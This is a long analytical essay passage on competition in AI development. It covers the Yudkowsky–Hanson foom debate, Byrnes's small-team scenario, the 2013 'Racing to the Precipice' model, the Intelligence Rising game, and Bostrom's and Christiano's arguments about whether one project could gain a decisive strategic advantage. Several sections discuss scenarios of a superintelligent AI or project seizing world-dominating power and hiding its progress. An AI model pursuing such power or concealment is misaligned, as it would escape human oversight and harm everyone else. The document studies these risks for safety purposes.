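Yudkowsky's analysis allowed for a path that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, later resembled closely for years. On this path, programmers with only partial insight push a mind smoothly up to average human ability, possibly with huge amounts of hardware, while the mind can't do AI theory itself. Yudkowsky thought this less likely and said that it would count against him "to some degree" if it happened.

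The reviewer didn't settle whether progress had come from many insights or few. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view. A commenter answered that the main idea of the transformer is very simple, and that the rest was mostly more computing power and a lot of engineering. If the commenter is right, there were few insights, as Yudkowsky expected, but only those who could pay for the computing and engineering could use them.

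### Where Hanson was wrong

Hanson admired Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world by hand, in a form a computer can reason about. It eventually held about 25 million statements. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and thought machines would be able to use it long before they could learn from ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky considered nearly all of it bogus, since storing the word "engineer" doesn't give a program any knowledge of engineers. The most capable systems now learn from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. No one has proved him wrong about reaching human-level intelligence this way, but raw data and a fairly simple architecture have achieved much more than that phrase suggests.

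Hanson also thought the first machine minds were slightly more likely to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, than hand-coded AI. The reviewer judged in 2023 that emulations were as far off as in 2008. Yudkowsky gets only modest credit for this, because both men gave their dates very wide margins of error.

The prediction of specialised AIs has not held up either. The companies at the frontier sell general models that write code, answer medical questions and translate, and they don't assemble these models from the products of many specialist suppliers. This is closer to Yudkowsky's point about toasters. An economy of specialists would have room for thousands of important AI builders, but general models have concentrated the frontier in a handful of companies.

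The reviewer thought Hanson probably did a little better. One commenter thought Yudkowsky did better, because most of his arguments still hold once a few large mistakes are removed. Yudkowsky agrees that he beat Hanson, but concedes that deep learning scaled and generalised sooner than the view he defended had implied. The verdict depends heavily on how much weight each prediction gets. The predictions about Cyc and brain emulation are useful for judging how well Hanson understood AI, but they have little bearing on how many developers there would be. The predictions about sharing and computing power are directly relevant to that question, and Hanson clearly did better on them.

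### A small team could still come from behind

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that language models look nothing like Yudkowsky's scenario, but thinks a small team may still be the first to build superintelligence. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of AI will overtake them. Byrnes notes that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who forecast a gradual takeoff, sees poor judgement in Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group would build superintelligence, an expectation Byrnes still holds.

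His main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm used over and over. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to its design. No one knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

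Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI on similar principles from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². He expects that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take another zero to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years.

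He expects the last stretch to be short because a brain-like AI would not start by imitating people. Language models gain useful abilities early by learning from human text, so companies could sell them long before they matched human experts. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would look unimpressive until its developers had solved nearly all the hard problems, then pass human level without slowing down.

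Yudkowsky's argument depended heavily on AI improving itself. Byrnes doesn't need that step, because he thinks an AI good enough at AI research would already be superhuman at most other things. His argument also doesn't require the algorithm to stay secret for long. He estimates that once it was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train their own AI. Even with the algorithm spreading that quickly, one project could still win if it turned its AI into a decisive advantage before the others caught up.

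In the most detailed reply, another AI safety researcher thought that weaker versions of the new method would arrive first. These would need far more computing power than the final version, so they would favour organisations with large data centres, and developers would probably combine them with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research. A simple central idea also doesn't guarantee quick progress. The essentials of language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but getting them to their present level took many years.

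AlphaZero is also a doubtful precedent. The same researcher estimated that a program like it needs 30 to 300 times more computation to improve from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. Chess and Go programs in general took many years to pass through the range of human skill.

Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so each component of the brain must have been useful when it first appeared. The commenter concluded that an AI with only some of those components should also be useful, and that others would notice it. Someone else answered that the modern steam engine also developed step by step, yet a copy built part by part may not run until the last part is in place. Byrnes replied that a partial brain-like AI could work and still attract no attention, because to be noticed it would have to do something that language models can't.

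When asked, the researcher who had written the detailed reply gave about a 3 percent chance to a narrow version of the scenario. In it, a team with less computing power than 32 H100s (high-end AI chips) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI and without the larger groups deliberately holding back. The estimate doesn't cover Byrnes's full view, which allows up to two years and doesn't require so little hardware. The researcher also gave about a 10 percent chance that AI will suddenly jump ahead by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

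The same researcher didn't consider the small-team view refuted. The huge investment in AI favoured the gradual view by about two to one, because the gradual view predicted such investment while the small-team view made almost no prediction about it. At that ratio, someone who had been 90 percent sure of the small-team view should now be about 82 percent sure.

Cheaper hardware supports Byrnes's case. According to one participant in the discussion, a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. More small groups will be able to afford such experiments, though it is unclear whether any of them will know what to try.

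### The five questions

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many developers? | One after takeoff: not yet testable | Many: borne out | One at first: not yet testable |
| What kind? | A small team: not yet testable | Firms trading specialised AIs: partly contradicted | A small group: not yet testable |
| How large a lead? | Small at first, then insurmountable: not yet testable | Modest, because information leaks: borne out | Possibly weeks, but decisive: not yet testable |
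| Hidden or sold? | Improvements kept inside: contradicted before takeoff | Traded widely: borne out | Probably never released before takeoff: not yet testable |
| Who follows, and how? | No one, because designs differ: contradicted before takeoff | Many, through common standards and leaks: borne out | Tens of thousands, once the method is known: not yet testable |

The table overstates Hanson's accuracy on the first question. He was right that there would be no single leader, but he imagined progress spread across an economy, whereas three companies have each led at different times since 2023.

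The second question can't be settled yet, because Yudkowsky expected a small group to build the AI that takes off, and no such AI exists. Leaving it open may seem generous to him, since his reasons for expecting a small group have mostly failed for the AI that does exist. On the fourth question, he once told Hanson that he would be suspicious of an UberTool company that talked about return on investment, because it would not be acting as if it believed in its own plan. By that test, the leading AI companies don't look much like UberTool, since they sell their models to anyone who will pay.

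Byrnes estimated that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years, between 2030 and 2050. He also expects that language models will never learn to found and run large companies without human help. If this premise fails before the new method arrives, a small team will have much less chance of being first with something better.

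## Several teams, one winner: the 2013 race model and the Intelligence Rising game

Some early writers expected many builders but only one winner. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between any number of teams to build the first true AI. The paper came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shulman was then a research fellow at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Like Yudkowsky, the three assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful. They asked how careful teams would be if each feared that another would get there first, whereas Yudkowsky had asked whether one project could outgrow all the others.

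### How the model works

The model has *n* teams, each with a capability *c* chosen at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. For example, a team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.3 scores 0.1. It loses to a less capable but more careless team with capability 0.3 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.2.

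The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race is over. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

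The value of µ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If µ is 0.5, that point is twice the largest possible difference in capability, so a weak team can easily beat a strong one by cutting corners. If µ is 10, cutting corners rarely changes the result.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

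**No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. This may sound odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were in much this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

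$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

**Public information.** Every team knows every capability, and only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team is content to lose as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is

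$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

provided that µ is no larger than *e*.

**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. Stronger teams take more care, because they will probably win anyway. For low values of µ the risk is

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$$

### A worked example

Take *e* = 1 and µ = 0.5, which means bitter rivals and a technology that rewards recklessness more than skill.

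| Teams | Average lead of the best team | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 75% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% | 95% |

Private information gives the same risks as public information here, because the two formulas coincide when *e* is 1 and µ is below 1.

Teams that know more behave more dangerously, which Armstrong and colleagues called "the curse of too much information". They found that having no information is always safest, but that whether public or private information is riskier can change. If enmity falls to 0.5 and µ stays the same, two teams run a risk of 50 percent with no information, 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information.

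The average lead follows from the random draw. If *n* points fall at random on a line of length µ, they cut it into *n* + 1 pieces with an average length of µ/(*n* + 1), and the lead is the piece between the two highest points. The same answer comes from averaging the gap over its probability distribution:

$$E[\Delta] = \int_0^{\mu} \Delta \, \frac{n(\mu-\Delta)^{n-1}}{\mu^n} \, d\Delta = \frac{\mu}{n+1}$$

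With public information, the winner's safety is its lead divided by *e*, so a smaller lead makes the AI more dangerous. Hanson had already argued that the best of many competitors leads by less than the best of a few. In this model, adding contestants is enough to bring the top two closer together, even without copying or leaks. The crowded field of the 2020s fits that pattern, with the leading companies usually weeks or a few months apart. But the formula assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range, and real laboratories have very unequal budgets.

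Adding teams reduces the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two under the formulas once µ passes about 3.8. The risk is only about 5 percent by then, so this effect applies mainly to races that were already fairly safe.

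These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on µ, which Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. If µ were 2 instead of 0.5, two bitter rivals with no information would both choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 75 percent to zero. The model is better evidence of whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but even on that, the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), draws lessons for policy only "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

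### A race that goes on after someone wins

In the 2013 model, the race ends when one team finishes, but the developers of the 2020s have kept releasing systems and overtaking one another. This doesn't refute the paper, which was about an AI powerful enough to transform the world. No one has built such an AI, so it is too early to test whether the first one will end the race. The model does, however, leave out much of the competition before that point.

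The 2013 model omits revenue for the runners-up. At maximum enmity a loser gets nothing, whereas in 2026 several companies sell rival AI models. Later modellers changed this assumption only gradually. *To regulate or not* (2019) divided development into many rounds but still described competitors trying to be first "to cross the finish line". In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in every round in proportion to their speed, so a team moving half as fast as its only rival still earns a third of the total. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rivalry between countries, lets the winner's advantage vary from zero to winner-takes-all.

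The original model can accommodate shared gains as lower enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used it to study a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away a share τ, enmity shrinks in effect by the factor

$$\lambda_e = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}$$

where *e*<sub>wc</sub> measures how little the companies care about the causes that receive the money. Suppose they value the donations as highly as winning, so that *e*<sub>wc</sub> is zero, and pledge half the prize. Effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and in the worked example with two teams and public information the risk drops from 83 to 67 percent. Ordinary sales by the runner-up should work in the same direction, since they also make losing less costly. But today's sales may be a poor guide to what a company would keep if a rival built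 something that made its products worthless.

Rivals can also see much of what the others have built, unlike in the no-information case. Outsiders test and rank public models soon after release, so the public-information case matches the field most closely, and in the 2013 model that knowledge is usually harmful. But knowing when a rival has stopped can make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each permanently stop development at any moment. Every step forward adds to a shared risk of disaster, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go past the point where the danger outweighs even the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both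 may race until disaster strikes.

The two results are compatible. Teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are and then make one choice they can't reverse, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn what a rival is doing in time to respond.

In another paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. They class the 2013 model as a static game, in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers that growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms are better off keeping pace if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5 percent a year.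 They may still race, because when the risk is in a middle range, each firm does best by racing if its rival races.

Firms find it harder to keep holding back if capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This also applies to today's laboratories, since public rankings don't include models they haven't released.

The basic worry about competition applies even without a finish line. By November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* could describe competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism.

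### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried the idea as an unstructured exercise in 2017, turned it into a tabletop game in 2019 and moved it online in 2020. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three of the game's designers saw while running 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

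The players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing large technology companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft in the United States and Baidu or Tencent in China. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and decides what AI research to pursue. It can keep either decision secret. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then determines the results, often with dice.

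In Intelligence Rising, research advances along two tracks, one for language and knowledge of the world and the other for acting in complex environments. The highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams also have a budget and soft, hard and cyber power, and all teams can lose under some conditions.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, usually two or three to a team. Think tanks, university courses, student groups, AI companies and insurers arranged sessions for their own members. Five larger games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

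One recurring result was "winners take all rather than winner takes all", with more than one team reaching radically transformative AI on the final turn. A typical route was a published breakthrough that several companies used at once. Each team then rolled separately for whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending.

Having several winners therefore adds a danger that the 2013 model leaves out, because only the winner's precautions matter in that model. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, decided by an independent roll, the chance that every system was safe would be 80 percent with one winner and 51 percent with three.

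The four teams seldom stayed separate. Chinese companies usually acted as one with their government, and American companies tended to side with theirs, though they deceived it more often. Theft of research or a model's trained parameters was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. When a team was about to deploy its system, facilitators almost always gave it the explicit choice to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

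### What the players' choices are worth as evidence

The ties are weaker evidence for a multi-lab future than they appear. Each turn covers two years, so one team could be more than a year ahead of another and still tie with it. Most of the leads observed since 2023 would fit within a single turn and so would not show up. The number of competitors is not evidence for such a future, because the designers fixed it in advance.

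The game's choice of competitors was partly right. The frontier consists mainly of American companies, with Chinese companies behind them, and Alphabet owns one of the three leaders. But Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent have not held the top score at any point since 2023, and the game had no teams for OpenAI or Anthropic, though it included Microsoft because of its investment in OpenAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game concentrated on big firms while small start-ups were producing the best products, and that it handled publishers of open models poorly. The lack of open-weight developers matters most for the question of who follows the leader, because a game without them will tend to exaggerate the role of theft in catching up.

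The results also come from a narrow group of people. The three facilitators designed the game, decided whether the players' actions succeeded and helped write the study. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns as "often" or "in quite a few games" rather than as counts. Their players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, many of whom had to imagine how the Chinese government would behave.

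Such players can still reveal how a situation looks from inside a role. People who care about safety found reasons to deploy anyway when playing a company close to the finish, though this doesn't show how likely a real chief executive is to do the same. Players can also help designers fix the game, as when one asked for better rules on computing power and the team wrote a new mechanism for it.

Players often objected to one scenario, in which a single company becomes rich enough to control everything. The facilitators couldn't tell whether this was sound judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed out that the East India Company had once dominated its world. Still, the objection suggests that by the early 2020s many people interested in AI found the single-company scenario hard to believe.

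A controlled experiment can test narrower claims. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing Safe or one and a half steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe choices also earned the player more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

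The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

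That pattern resembles the public-information version of the 2013 model, in which a comfortable lead lets the leader be careful. But the experiment doesn't test the model's central danger, that one team's carelessness ruins everyone, because a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

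## Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): how long a lead would have to be

In the 2013 race model, a long lead lets the winning team take precautions. A year later, Bostrom asked whether a lead could be long enough to end the competition permanently. Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compares the frontrunner's lead with the length of the takeoff. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the first project becomes superintelligent before the second begins its takeoff. If the takeoff is much longer than the lead, several projects go through it at the same time, and perhaps none gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

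### Fast, moderate and slow takeoff

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information and tools of a developed country in 2014. It ends at strong superintelligence, meaning intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. He thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one at the same time. He thought a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several.

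He considered a slow takeoff improbable, though he didn't rule it out. His reasoning starts from a simple relation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance might fall around the human level, for example if one missing insight had been holding back progress, or if the system could suddenly absorb the contents of the internet. Optimization power should rise, because a promising project attracts investment and because the system starts to contribute to its own improvement. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to that improvement than everyone else combined.

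Bostrom imagines a system that doubles in capability every 18 months while people do the work. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and after 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable as at the crossover. The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, which physical limits would prevent. He offers the curve only as an illustration, and other assumptions would produce a slower one.

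### Six races between superpowers

To gauge how long a lead typically lasts, Bostrom looked at technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The years and gaps here are his.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
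| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

(The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb doesn't match the dates beside it. It presumably runs to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb.)

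Bostrom concluded that lags typically last a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The median lag in the table is 20 months, but three of the six lags were four months or less and the other three were at least three years. Six cases split this widely are a weak basis for predicting the lag in another race.

The last column shows a bigger difference from AI. In these races, the two leaders could be close while everyone else was far behind. The superpowers put people into space within a month of each other, but the next country took another 42 years. In September 2026, by contrast, ten AI developers were at the frontier or within about a year and a half of it.

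Bostrom suspected that mathematical discoveries, which need no new factories, were a closer analogy for AI than rockets. In 1976 and 1978, academics published two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Cryptographers at a British intelligence agency had known them since the early 1970s. The agency's lead lasted for years without outsiders knowing about it, so a hidden lead in AI is not far-fetched.

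### What lengthens or shortens a lead

Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leader. Followers can copy the leader's ideas, spy on it, or learn from its success that the technology is possible. Governments can tax, seize or break up a company that gets too far ahead. But a follower can fall too far behind to benefit, like a cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders in front. It may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them. A leader with a big enough advantage might also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals.

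An AI that does its own research could also keep secrets better than a human organisation. Companies struggle to keep secrets partly because employees become unhappy, take bribes or leave for a competitor. The parts of an AI need not have interests of their own, so it could grow without becoming more likely to leak secrets.

Ideas spread easily between AI companies in the 2010s, often because the companies allowed it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, sometimes with the code, while staff and interns carried ideas from one company to another. The most talented researchers wanted to publish to build a reputation, so companies that wanted to hire them had a reason to let them. Bostrom expected an inventor to enjoy a brief monopoly even on a published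 idea, because copying takes time and effort. He also warned that more openness could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived, leaving the winner no time for safety. The leading companies now keep the parameters of their best models secret, but rivals have matched every public lead.

But leads can't shrink to nothing unless the competitors coordinate. Bostrom thought that if two projects took different approaches and one worked better, the other might need many months to switch, even if it could watch its rival closely. A reader in Grace's online reading group wondered why a project with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader suggested that the project might take a while to accept that its own technology was losing, and that the code might be written for different computing resources. The first reasoning models fit Bostrom's estimate well, since they kept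 OpenAI in the lead for 200 days.

### Today's gaps in Bostrom's terms

The gap is about seven weeks between one leading model and the next, about four months between the frontier and the best open-weight models, and about seven months between American and Chinese models.

If takeoff lasted a week, a project with a seven-week lead would finish six weeks before its nearest rival began, so the large number of competitors in 2026 would not affect the result. But in a 20-year takeoff, a project with a seven-month lead would be only 3 percent of the way through when its nearest rival started.

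Bostrom's example of a moderate takeoff lasts one year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival even reached the crossover. He thought this would be a decisive advantage, even though both projects would be in takeoff at the same time. The same holds for any lead longer than the final three months, such as four or seven months, however slow the earlier part was. A seven-week lead would be too short, because the follower would be about six weeks past its own crossover when the leader finished.

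The test may be too strict, though, because growth after the crossover can be steep enough to turn a short lead in time into an enormous lead in capability. The next table applies the three gaps to Bostrom's 18-month curve. It sets capability at the crossover to 1 and assumes the follower repeats the leader's path without copying anything.

| Lead | Leader's advantage at its crossover | Follower's capability when the leader reaches 1,000 |
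|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 6% | 15 |
| Four months | 17% | 6 |
| Seven months | 31% | 3 |

Bostrom compares the race to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap between them grows as the first one reaches the top and speeds down the other side. A project that was barely ahead at the crossover would be about 65 times as capable as its nearest rival a year and a half later. The rival would reach that level only seven weeks afterwards, so the outcome would depend on what the leader could do in that time.

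That calculation is the best case for the leader, because it assumes no copying. Grace also points out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from outside the system, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A takeoff of several years would therefore probably keep today's competitors close together, unless nearly all the growth came in the last few months and the leader could keep its methods secret during that time.

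### Who builds it and who controls it

Bostrom left open how large the winning project would be. He expected a large project to build the first brain emulation, because the work would need a lot of equipment and many kinds of expertise. For AI, he thought either a very large research programme or a small group might succeed, and he couldn't rule out a lone hacker. A big organisation would have the advantage if the system had many parts that needed careful tuning. A small team might be able to build a simple system based on a few basic principles, especially if earlier researchers had published most of what the team needed.

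In chapter 4, Bostrom allows that the first machine to reach human level might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers that nobody could cheaply scale up. In chapter 5, however, he writes that AI research, unlike brain emulation, "requires only a personal computer" and would therefore be hard for governments to monitor. The first passage describes frontier AI development in 2026 much better.

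Bostrom expected governments to act if they saw a takeoff coming. A state would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it thought was close to a takeoff. It might try to acquire a foreign project through spying, theft, kidnapping, bribery or conquest, or destroy one that it couldn't acquire. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects, but Bostrom thought they would probably start once respected scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be imminent.

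Governments could still miss the importance of advanced AI, because officials might associate the subject with cranks, industry might lobby against alarm, and political leaders might ignore good advice. Bostrom recalls that physicists went to extraordinary lengths to interest Franklin Roosevelt in the atomic bomb, and that Roosevelt remained sceptical even when the Manhattan Project was at full scale. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction or running the buildings. The US government, rather than these workers, decided what to do with the bomb, and it answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults.

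The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months, a possibly decisive advantage that it didn't use to rule the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike during that time. The American government instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom thinks human organisations often hold back because they are wary of large gambles and irreversible acts, and because conspirators have reason to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power, 35 of the 60 can then push out the other 25. A single AI with a single set of goals would not have this problem.

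America's four-year lead may not have been decisive at all, since a lead matters little if the technology isn't powerful enough. A participant in Grace's reading group noted that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled it.

### Christiano's 10,000-fold objection

In a guest contribution to the same reading group in 2014, Christiano argued that anyone who expects AI to give one project a decisive advantage must explain why AI differs from other technologies. A small group with a better technology normally does research more slowly than the rest of the world, because the rest of the world is much larger. The group also normally sells or leases the technology, which is more useful when more people use it. War makes sharing riskier, but even then Christiano expected countries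 to form coalitions and share until only a handful of factions remained. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world.

The world economy produced roughly $80 trillion in 2014, or 80,000 times the team's $1 billion budget. If a budget is a fair measure of productive power, a 10,000-fold increase would give the team $10 trillion, an eighth of world output. Christiano acknowledged in the discussion that this would be only a modest fraction. A 1,000-fold increase would give the team $1 trillion, which he noted was less than the world's militaries had.

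The required gain falls as the budget rises. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only an 800-fold improvement to match the world economy of 2014. So although the high cost of frontier AI keeps small teams out, it makes a decisive advantage somewhat more plausible for the few companies that can pay.

One reader objected that a project doesn't need to match the whole economy. It might only need to control a carefully chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and it wouldn't have to produce anything if it could steal wealth faster than the world created it. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought a state was more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than a company was to rob the world without serious consequences.

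But Christiano accepted one version of the argument, in which AI research suddenly becomes far more valuable than everything else and a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find that it has 90 percent. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, or other people would invest in the same thing. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give a project a decisive advantage. They disagreed mostly about whether such changes were likely.

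In the more recent *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the key sector may be AI deployment and infrastructure. The paper models two competing blocs and finds that winning the race in that sector may be enough, even without winning the frontier race. Rivals with models of nearly equal capability could therefore still end up with very unequal power. The analysis leaves out third countries and alliances, which Christiano expected to restrain a leader, and its results are not calibrated forecasts.

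### Kokotajlo's argument for slow takeoff, and his mistake

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's view that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should have the same effect.

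Bostrom then had to explain how one project could get that far ahead when the rest of the world together invents more. In his toy model, each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them private. Every project can use the published discoveries as well as its own private ones. The project that has kept the most discoveries to itself therefore knows the most, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries, and the extra knowledge helps it discover more.

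A project that hoards its discoveries can still lose its lead if its secrets leak or its money runs out. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because people would still be working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought investors would wait for profits, since Google's parent company was then losing about a billion dollars a year on its AI laboratory DeepMind. Rivals might form a coalition and withhold their own discoveries from the leader, but he thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depended on rare, talented people talking face to face.

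In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition, and the frontrunner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, which requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. He saw at least a 30 percent chance, even in Christiano's future, that one project or AI would become able to take a decisive advantage.

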